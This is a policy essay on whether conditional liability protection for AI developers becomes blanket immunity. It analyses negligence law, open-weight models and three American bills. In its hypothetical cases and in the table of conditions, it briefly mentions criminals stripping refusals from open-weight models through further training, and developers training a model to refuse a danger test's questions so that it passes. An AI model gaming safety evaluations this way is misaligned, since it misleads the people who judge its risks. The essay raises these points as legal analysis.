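# The objection that conditional liability protection for AI developers becomes blanket immunity

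## What a conditional harbor is, and what the objection claims

A conditional harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces an AI developer's civil liability if the developer meets stated conditions. Civil liability is the obligation to compensate people for injuries, and does not include criminal punishment or regulatory fines. The developer might have to publish safety reports, test a model before release, or obtain approval from a certifier, a private body authorized to declare that a developer or model meets the conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls immunity in exchange for audits and disclosures a "carrot", and compares it with the "stick" of ordinary lawsuits and the "net" of compensation schemes that pay victims regardless of who was at fault.

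Critics object that the conditions stop constraining anyone, so the harbor becomes a blanket shield that in practice protects nearly every developer from liability for nearly every harm. Three American bills have drawn this objection: the RISE Act, Illinois SB 3444 and California SB 813. The objection is hardest to answer for open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

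### Suing a developer under ordinary law

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of it, and it varies by state. It applies to new technologies without any new statute. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove four things.

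The first is a duty of care. Companies owe reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. The duty is much narrower for financial loss and emotional distress, so a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no negligence claim. Courts also disagree about the duty to guard against other people's crimes. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that states have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and could divide in the same way over misuse of AI.

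The next element is breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. To decide this, the jury hears about testing, safeguards and industry practice. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a user's suicide, OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly before release and added guardrails.

Causation is often the hardest element to prove. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars have largely sidestepped it because it is so difficult to decide whether AI caused a given accident. The plaintiff must also connect the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer carelessly failed to run a safety test, she must show that the test would have changed something, such as leading the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this burden when the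 evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court upheld an inference of causation where a negligent act had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

Last, the plaintiff proves her damages, the losses for which she wants payment. Reckless conduct can add punitive damages on top.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbor whose dog slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbor pays, however careful he was. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and seldom add to it. Product liability mixes strict and negligence-like rules. In 2025 the trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*,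 the first major suit over a foundation-model chatbot, held that the chatbot was a product, but the question remains open in most states. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which is roughly the opposite of a harbor.

A harbor reduces a developer's liability more under strict liability than under negligence. In a negligence suit, a developer can already contest breach by citing its testing and reporting as evidence of care. Under strict liability, taking care is not a defense, so a harbor conditioned on these practices would create a new one.

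### What open weights change

A developer that keeps its weights private and serves the model over the internet can log requests, suspend users and correct faults, but if it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies. Anyone with modest technical skill can train a copy further and remove its safeguards. Ramakrishnan describes the release as irreversible and says it hands over every capability of the model, including those that only later training reveals.

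Each of these facts matters in a lawsuit. The developer does not know who its users are, so it cannot screen or warn them. The victim of a cyberattack may be unable to show which open-weight model the attacker used, since no company holds a log. This gives a developer a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release, although under negligence it must weigh that against the chance that a jury will find the choice itself careless. If the model was modified, a court must also decide whose model did the harm. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. Because people have stripped safeguards from open-weight models for years, a court could well find that alteration foreseeable, and the developer would remain responsible.

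Developers do not gain immunity under present law by making their AI open source. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi traces the belief that they do to the discredited doctrine that charities need not pay for the harm they cause. Some policymakers would nonetheless protect developers outright. According to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), the White House's March 2026 legislative framework recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully.

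### Four legal effects, from strongest to weakest

Statutes can attach different consequences to meeting the same conditions.

*Immunity* bars the claim altogether. An *affirmative defense* is a fact that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it, so the developer must prove that it met the conditions. A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side disproves it, in this case that the developer took due care. The weakest protection treats compliance as *mere evidence of care*, which the jury weighs with the other evidence.

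In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder publishes the weights of a language model. A statute protects developers from liability if they test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, and Alder has done both. Before release, one of its engineers warned in a memo that a few hours of further training would remove the model's refusals to write malicious software, but Alder did nothing. A year later, a criminal removes the refusals and uses the modified model to write ransomware that disables the machines at a dialysis clinic. A patient suffers lasting injury and sues Alder for negligence. The police have found the modified copy on the criminal's laptop, so nobody disputes which model he used.

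| Effect of meeting the conditions | The patient's suit |
|---|---|
| Immunity | The judge dismisses the suit at an early stage. The patient's lawyers probably never see the memo. |
| Affirmative defense | Alder must prove that it tested and published. The patient can attack that proof, for instance by showing that the report left out a failed test. If the proof stands she loses, and the memo makes no difference. |
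| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that Alder took due care. The memo is evidence against that conclusion, so the patient can still win. With no evidence of carelessness she loses. |
| Mere evidence of care | Alder shows the jury its tests, the patient shows the memo, and the jury decides how much each is worth. |

The steps in this ranking are uneven. The large one is between an affirmative defense and a rebuttable presumption, because under a presumption or mere evidence, a plaintiff can still win by proving that the developer was in fact careless. Immunity and an affirmative defense have nearly the same effect when the condition is easy to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of SB 813, described a defense that rested on a private certificate as "near total immunity". A rebuttable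 presumption may add little to mere evidence, because a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway. It matters most when the plaintiff can point only to the model's own behavior. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, and a presumption of due care could block that inference.

A developer doesn't need a safe harbor to present its compliance with a standard as evidence of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, by default, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) extends the point to voluntary AI standards, which already carry weight in American negligence cases. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed SB 813, concluded that if a certifier sets good standards, a company can already tell the jury that it followed them.

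### The case for harbors

Supporters start from legal uncertainty, which is considerable. Courts have decided very few cases about general-purpose models. It is not yet clear how they will define the duty of care or which kinds of misuse they will treat as foreseeable, and fifty states may give different answers. A narrow system, such as one that reads medical scans, can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that developers struggle to foresee them and insurers struggle to price them. Even a careful company may pay to settle a weak claim. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, thinks liability has probably driven socially valuable products such as vaccines off the market, and he cites research that attributes the revival of vaccine development to legal protection for manufacturers. A list of conditions that a developer can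 check in advance removes much of this uncertainty.

The argument differs for small and open-weight developers. A large company can absorb years of litigation, while a university laboratory that publishes a model may earn nothing from it and cannot police its use. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warned that liability for downstream harm would probably harm open developers disproportionately, and credited open models with countering market concentration and improving transparency. Outside researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including most research into how a model works internally. An early proposal for a harbor came from supporters of open models. In comments to a federal agency, the American advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) discussed a "certification and testing safe harbor for open foundation models".

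A harbor that rewards testing and disclosure can also lead developers to produce information that no statute compels. Ordinary tort law can instead punish a company for looking into its own risks, because a record of known dangers helps plaintiffs prove foreseeability and can expose the company to punitive damages. If Alder's engineer had never written the memo, the patient would have a weaker case, and a company's lawyers know this. Ramakrishnan finds this deterrent especially worrying in AI, because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

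This last argument is sound, but it does not require a strong harbor. Test records already help defendants as well as plaintiffs, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises companies to keep them as a crucial defense. California and New York have enacted laws that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, so a harbor that asked only for these would reward companies for what they must do anyway. Legislatures can also encourage testing through penalties. One option Ramakrishnan raises is extra damages against a developer that injures someone and had not employed independent evaluators, which would reward investigation while leaving victims their claims. Legal certainty is a better reason for a harbor because it is harder to provide by other means.

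### How a harbor could become a blanket shield

Critics use "blanket" for three different failures. In the first, everyone qualifies easily. A short report or a routine test is enough, so careless developers receive the same protection as careful ones. In the second, the protection outlasts the facts that justified it. A model may look harmless when tested and prove dangerous a year later, when people have found better ways to use it, but the developer is still protected. In the third, nobody ever loses protection, either because no one checks compliance after the first grant or because the body with power to withdraw it never does. A demanding entrance test prevents only the first failure.

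The argument that harbors end up this way rests on four premises:

1. **Conditions become box-checking.** Developers learn which documents and tests satisfy the rule and produce those, whether or not they make the model safer. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, made this complaint about an earlier bill that tied liability to a list of precautions. He wanted companies to ask how to make a system safe, instead of which boxes would keep the attorney general from proving a violation.
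2. **Tests at release miss later capabilities.** What a test finds depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to find out what a model can do. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective methods may come to light only after release.
3. **Industry shapes the conditions.** Capture is a regulated industry's control over the rules or bodies meant to constrain it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts in many states are a harder target for lobbying than one agency, and a harbor moves the decision away from those courts. Where certifiers compete for clients, the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected them to lower their standards.
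4. **Protection removes the reason to do more than the conditions require.** Once a developer qualifies, extra precautions no longer reduce what it might have to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who are open to conditional harbors, warn that this could freeze safety practice at a time when the field still understands little.

The first three premises concern the quality of the conditions, so better conditions could in principle answer them. The fourth applies however good the conditions are. Suppose the conditions demand serious work, the tests reveal everything the model will ever be able to do, and independent scientists wrote the rules without any company's influence. Alder meets the conditions and receives immunity. The following month, a researcher publishes a cheap method that makes refusals much harder to remove. Alder could build it into its next model, but if that model would also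 qualify for immunity without it, adding it saves Alder nothing in damages. Alder then has no legal reason to make the improvement, even though every condition worked as intended.

Ordinary negligence also limits how much care a developer must take, since a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains. But a jury sets that limit after the injury, based on the precautions available when the developer acted, and the developer cannot know beforehand exactly what the limit will be. If other companies had adopted the new method, Alder's failure to use it would count against Alder. A harbor replaces this changing standard with one that stays fixed until someone amends it. Weil objects that even the changing negligence standard lags, because a plaintiff can hardly prove that a developer should have used a precaution nobody had yet invented. He therefore favors strict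 liability.

How much the fourth premise matters depends on the harbor's legal effect. The premise applies fully to immunity and to an affirmative defense. Under a rebuttable presumption, much of the incentive survives, because evidence that a developer ignored a cheap and well-known safeguard can help defeat the presumption. Nearly all of the incentive survives if compliance is merely evidence of care. The premise alone does not turn a harbor into a blanket shield, since developers that miss demanding conditions can still be held liable. It also assumes that ordinary liability gave developers a reason to do more. Alder faced a serious claim only because the police found the laptop. If they had not, the patient might never have learned which model wrote the ransomware, and the harbor would have removed an incentive that was already weak.

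## Three American bills that drew the objection

The federal RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444 would grant immunity with exceptions. California SB 813 originally offered an affirmative defense, but legislators had removed nearly all of that protection by the time the bill became law in September 2026. The RISE Act covers harm from errors in professional work, the Illinois bill covers catastrophes, and California's first draft covered almost any physical injury or property damage.

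### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced S. 2081, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, on June 12, 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes while a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as physicians and lawyers, are licensed people who exercise independent judgment and owe their clients a duty of care.

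To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, the evaluation methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first message), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for the people whose ratings train the model. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

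The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must publish a written reason with each redaction. The bill names no agency to review those reasons, so an improper redaction would probably be discovered only if an injured client sued and challenged it.

The duty to update is looser. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its model misreads a common blood test, and the error injures a patient on March 20. The developer has not missed its deadline, so it keeps its immunity unless its silence was reckless.

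The immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or any use outside professional services. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and disregards it, while a negligent one may have failed to notice it. For developers that publish the documents, the bill therefore raises the fault a client must prove from negligence to recklessness. This is clear from its definition of an error, which includes false outputs that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", the kind of harm that negligence suits usually concern.

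Senator Cynthia Lummis anticipated the objection. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity for AI" and pointed to its disclosure requirement. Her office argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. She said professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give.

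Her denial is right about the bill's scope, since a person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home keeps every claim she has now. But some clients of professionals would have nobody to sue. Suppose a doctor asks a model which drugs are safe to combine, and the model omits a rare interaction. The patient can sue for malpractice if a careful doctor would have caught the omission. Otherwise, the doctor did nothing wrong, and the developer is immune unless it was reckless.

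The conditions also require only disclosure. A developer that reports poor accuracy in its model card still qualifies, on the theory that professionals will read the card and choose accordingly. That theory is more plausible for a hospital with a purchasing department than for a lawyer working alone.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill's stated effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

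### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. According to a review of the text by PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, the bill would protect developers of "frontier" models, defined as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. The protection covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage.

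The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The second condition is the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, which would bar a developer from arguing in its defense that its model acted on its own.

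A developer would not be liable for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. The protocol must summarize seven subjects, including testing, risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the monitoring of deployed models. The transparency report summarizes the results of the safety assessment and what the developer did about them. The developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information and the security of the model, a broader permission than the RISE Act gives.

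A developer also need not publish a new protocol for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated. It would also count as compliant if it signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, or if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that already follows the European rules would have little more to do in Illinois.

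OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of its policy staff, testified in favor. She warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements and argued that state laws can help if they lead toward a federal system. In a statement to CBS News for *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the company said it wanted a consistent safety framework with penalties like those in California and New York. These are reasons for uniform reporting rules, but they do not explain why a company that publishes its reports should also be protected from claims by the people it injures.

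Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It testified instead for SB 3261, which would require developers to have their safety and child protection plans independently audited and to report serious incidents to the state attorney general. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that SB 3261 would also make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

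Two legal scholars cited in the previous section, Weil and Lior, also criticized SB 3444. Weil told Munis that the bill offers "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Lior objected to the fault standard because a defendant's state of mind usually does not matter for highly dangerous activities, and because it would be very hard to prove that a company did something intentionally with AI. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts have not yet applied to AI developers. But her objection also holds under current law, because the bill requires plaintiffs to prove more than negligence.

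SB 3444's exception for recklessness is less useful to victims than it looks. To survive an early motion to dismiss, a plaintiff would probably need facts that suggest recklessness. The best evidence of what a company knew is usually in its internal documents, which she normally can't obtain until her suit survives that motion. A company that avoids investigating a risk would also be harder to call reckless, since it could say it never knew of the risk.

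Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said there was no reason existing AI companies should face reduced liability. He cited his group's poll, in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the poll was about exemption in general, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge liability protection that companies had to earn.

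The bill's conditions come close to the first of the three failures that critics call "blanket", in which everyone qualifies easily. Nobody has to approve the protocol, and Munis found no means of enforcing it. However, the bill covers only a narrow range of harms. Oddly, the lower limit of that range means that if a careless developer's model helped someone build a chemical weapon, the victims could sue for negligence if it injured 99 people but not if it injured 100.

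Treating the largest disasters differently is partly defensible, because at that scale even a rich company may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, and so not fully deterred by them. Yet the threat of losing everything it owns still gives a company a strong reason to be careful, and SB 3444 would remove that threat. The federal Price-Anderson Act took another approach to the same problem in nuclear power. It led to insurance pools, funded by nuclear companies, that paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as a decent step for AI too, because insurers would then have to work out the risks. Weil cautioned that nuclear companies also face detailed safety regulation, and that having the government cover AI's extreme risks without comparable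 rules would amount to giving up on reducing them.

By mid-April Cunningham had backed away, writing to Politico that it was "highly unlikely" the final bill would include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence. The full Senate had until May 15 to vote. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 and lists no further action as of July. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

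### California SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 is the only one of the three to become law. The original bill would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Legislators first weakened its liability clause, then removed it, and later added a much milder rule about audits. The table shows what a certificate, or later an audit, would have meant for a defendant.

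| Version | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | An affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, if the model or application held a certificate at the time of the injury. The defense did not apply to intentional misconduct. |
| Amendment for the April 29, 2025 hearing | A rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model or application took due care. |
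| January 5, 2026 | No liability rule. |
| Law signed September 9, 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. |

The first version offered the broadest protection in any of the three bills and would have protected even reckless conduct. In its analysis for the April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee read the clause as also protecting businesses that deploy AI and the people who use it. The committee gave the example of a company that buys self-driving vehicles running a certified application, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on public roads anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that businesses using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally.

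A coalition of child protection and technology policy groups gave a more extreme example, in which a certified armed drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. They wrote that the developer would be protected even if the certifier had begun withdrawing the certificate, because the defense depended only on whether the certificate was still in force when the injury happened.

Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported it. They argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could write strong standards and revise them quickly while remaining accountable to government. McNerney hoped to raise safety standards without "endless red tape".

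Business groups opposed the bill even while it offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce found key terms such as "heightened care" too vague and disliked the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards organizations. Their opposition is some evidence that not every developer could have obtained a certificate without effort, since the groups would presumably have welcomed easy immunity. They may also have expected certification to become compulsory in practice, because customers and courts would ask why a company lacked it.

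McNerney accepted the change to a rebuttable presumption for the April hearing, and the committee passed the bill by ten votes to none. The new clause was mild even for a presumption, because it covered only developers and a plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". In the hypothetical case from the previous section, the engineer's memo would probably have rebutted the presumption, provided the patient's lawyers could obtain it.

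By January 2026 the bill had lost even the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the version dated January 5, lists a new state commission and a system of "independent verification organizations" among the bill's provisions, but no rule about lawsuits. It repeats a cost estimate that mentions the presumption, but that estimate uses the old name for the certifiers and evidently describes an earlier text. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also include the presumption in the earlier scheme and omit it afterward. TechNet still opposed the bill and now complained that it "lacks clear incentives". That complaint was fair, because companies had lost the main legal benefit of volunteering for review.

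The legislature passed the final text at the end of August, and the governor signed it on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate verification organizations, including rules for their independence and suspension. Developers do not have to hire a verification organization. Failure to follow a standard identified under the law does not by itself make anyone liable.

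The clause on lawsuits applies when a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system allegedly caused harm and an audit followed a standard identified under the law. It makes the audit relevant whether or not the defendant did well, so a plaintiff could use an unfavorable audit against a developer, and a developer could use a favorable one in its defense. The audit counts only as evidence of care, which is the weakest of the four legal effects and roughly what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025.

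California's experience shows that legislators can keep a voluntary verification system and drop the liability shield. No one knows yet whether companies will volunteer without the shield, because the agency has until 2028 to set up the system.

### Open weights and modified copies

Of the three bills, only the first version of SB 813 would have threatened the injured dialysis patient's suit against Alder, depending on whether Alder's certificate still applied to a copy of its model that somebody else had altered. The RISE Act would not affect her suit, because the criminal who used the open-weight model was not a licensed professional serving a client. SB 3444 would not affect it either. One injury is far below that bill's threshold, and even a hundred deaths from the ransomware would not qualify, because a person directed the attack and used no weapon on the bill's list.

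None of the provisions described above answers that question. SB 813 required certifiers to explain which updates would need a new certificate, but a developer controls only its own updates, not what strangers do to a downloaded copy. Alder would lose the defense if a court treated the altered copy as a new model, but if the court treated it as the certified model, the defense would cover software without its safeguards. To keep the defense, Alder would have to argue that the copy was still its model, the opposite of what it would argue in an ordinary lawsuit.

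The RISE Act does not mention open weights, but its definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product or markets one under its own name. A company that adapts an open-weight model for law firms would have to publish its own model card and specification to gain immunity. The bill leaves unclear whether the original developer would also be immune for errors in the adapted version. The duty to update is also poorly suited to open weights. It begins when a developer discovers a new failure mode, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer. When the developer updates its model card, people running old copies may never read it.

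PPC Land's account of SB 3444 mentions no special treatment for open weights. The bill's threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, so a large enough open-weight model would qualify on the same terms as one available only through a company's servers. Its developer would have to describe how it monitors deployed models and responds to problems, but could truthfully report that it does little of either for downloaded copies.

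California's final rule handles modification better than any of these. The words "development, modification, or use" let a company that adapts a model rely on an audit of its own. If someone has removed the safeguards the auditor examined, a jury can give the audit of the original model less weight. A fixed defense would have forced the court to decide whether the certificate covered the modified copy.

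Neither the RISE Act nor the enacted SB 813 contains a separate safe harbor for open-weight developers like the one Public Knowledge discussed in 2024. Such a safe harbor would have to deal directly with altered copies of their models. The bills that would expand liability have done more to address altered copies than the bills that would limit it.

### Federal drafts that would expand liability

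On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would clarify who is liable when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause harm. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes a bill to help injured people recover damages from developers. The dialysis patient is a third party because she never used Alder's model. Trahan's draft addresses the difficulty of bringing a claim like hers, whereas a harbor sets out what a developer must do to avoid one.

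Republicans have also proposed more liability. In October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A recklessness standard can give developers an incentive to avoid testing what their agents can do. The phrase "had reason to know" removes that incentive, because a developer could not escape liability by avoiding the tests.

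Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went further in a discussion draft she released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harms ranging from physical injury to lost money and damaged reputations. Contracts could not waive the right to bring these claims. The draft would treat a business that deploys an AI product as its developer if the business substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product.

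The proposed AI LEAD Act also counts people who substantially modify a product as developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Being able to sue the modifier helps a victim only if the modifier can pay. Blackburn's draft therefore includes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one responsible party. If Alder and the criminal had both contributed to the patient's injury, she could collect the whole award from Alder. The Future of Life Institute (2026) takes the same approach in its model bill on product liability.

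Congress has mostly focused on regulation, which can affect lawsuits indirectly through preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. A broad preemption clause could work as a safe harbor without mentioning immunity, if courts read it to displace negligence claims as well as state AI statutes. The RISE Act would explicitly give qualifying developers immunity that overrides state-law claims. The White House framework of March 2026 favored protecting developers from claims over misuse.

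The most detailed House proposal has moved away from broad preemption. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Hendrix notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that the draft expressly preserved state laws of general applicability. Those laws include ordinary negligence law.

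In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the largest models to disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on these subjects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan announced a revision on November 19 that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published its full text by the end of the month. Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for developers that defy a federal order restricting a dangerous model. Penalties of that size could deter a developer, but the money would go to the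 government rather than to anyone the model has injured.

Senate leaders have discussed a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reporting on talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text when these reports appeared in September. A duty enforced only by the commerce secretary would leave victims no better off than they are now, and they would be worse off if the override reached state tort law. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on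 AI* reports that by November Cruz was hoping for agreement in the next Congress.

Anthropic has circulated an early private draft of its own federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require testing, published safety plans and regular outside evaluation. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. So Anthropic too wants more uniform rules, although it opposed the liability shield in Illinois.

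Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

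## Whether testing and disclosure conditions become box-checking

Under the RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444, nobody would have to check a developer's documents unless an injured person sued. Critics expect that courts would then confirm only that the documents exist, and that developers would put as little work into them as they could while still passing.

### Why courts would settle for a document's existence

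Suppose Alder's safe harbor depends on a published report about dangerous-capability testing. Alder's lawyer can prove that the report exists by giving the judge a copy and evidence of the date it went online. But the judge can't decide whether the tests were any good without knowing what the testers tried, what they left out and what better testers would have found. That takes expert witnesses and Alder's internal records, and the two sides' experts will probably disagree.

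Timing also pushes judges in this direction, because defendants usually raise immunity at the start of a case, when the judge has little beyond the published report. The judge would therefore rule on immunity, the strongest form of protection, when there is the least evidence about how good the tests were.

Suppose thorough testing would cost Alder $5 million and routine testing $200,000. If either qualifies Alder for immunity, the safe harbor gives it no reason to spend the extra $4.8 million, though its customers or engineers might give it one. Under a bill with an exception for recklessness, Alder could even lose its protection by testing thoroughly, if the tests revealed a danger that it then ignored.

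Even if everyone acts in good faith, lawyers can advise other developers to copy a thin report once a court has accepted it, and the next judge will see a report that looks normal for the industry.

### Four kinds of condition

Conditions differ in what a court has to check, and a developer can meet any of them without making its model safer.

| Condition | What the court checks | How Alder could comply without improving safety |
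|---|---|---|
| Publishing: release a safety report | Whether the report exists and covers the listed subjects | Reuse the last model's report with new figures |
| Procedure: test before release | Whether someone ran the tests | Run the tests, then release the model unchanged whatever they show |
| Adequacy: test reasonably, or as well as other developers | How good the tests were | Match other developers that also test poorly |
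| Results: score below a danger threshold | The score, and whether the test was valid | Train the model to refuse the test's own questions |

In the hypothetical ransomware case, Alder met a publishing condition and a procedure condition and still ignored its engineer's memo. A results condition comes closest to requiring safety, but it works only if the test measures danger accurately. This problem is worst for open-weight models, because a low danger score may reflect refusals that a user can remove, as the criminal who attacked the dialysis clinic did.

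The RISE Act makes immunity conditional on publishing a model card, but sets a weak standard for the card's adequacy. As introduced in the US Senate, it defines a model card as a document that follows industry standards and describes the product "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". An injured client could argue that a developer's card was too thin to count, but she would have to compare it with other companies' cards. If the whole industry writes thin ones, the developer keeps its immunity.

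### Weil's criticism of SB 1047

Weil made his complaint about box-checking in 2024, when California legislators were considering SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have placed new duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, rather than offering them a safe harbor. It would have given them two ways to comply.

A developer could claim an exemption if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might develop, certain hazardous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone carry out a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. A developer that could not rule these out had to adopt safeguards, including a shutdown switch, "appropriate" cybersecurity and a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harms.

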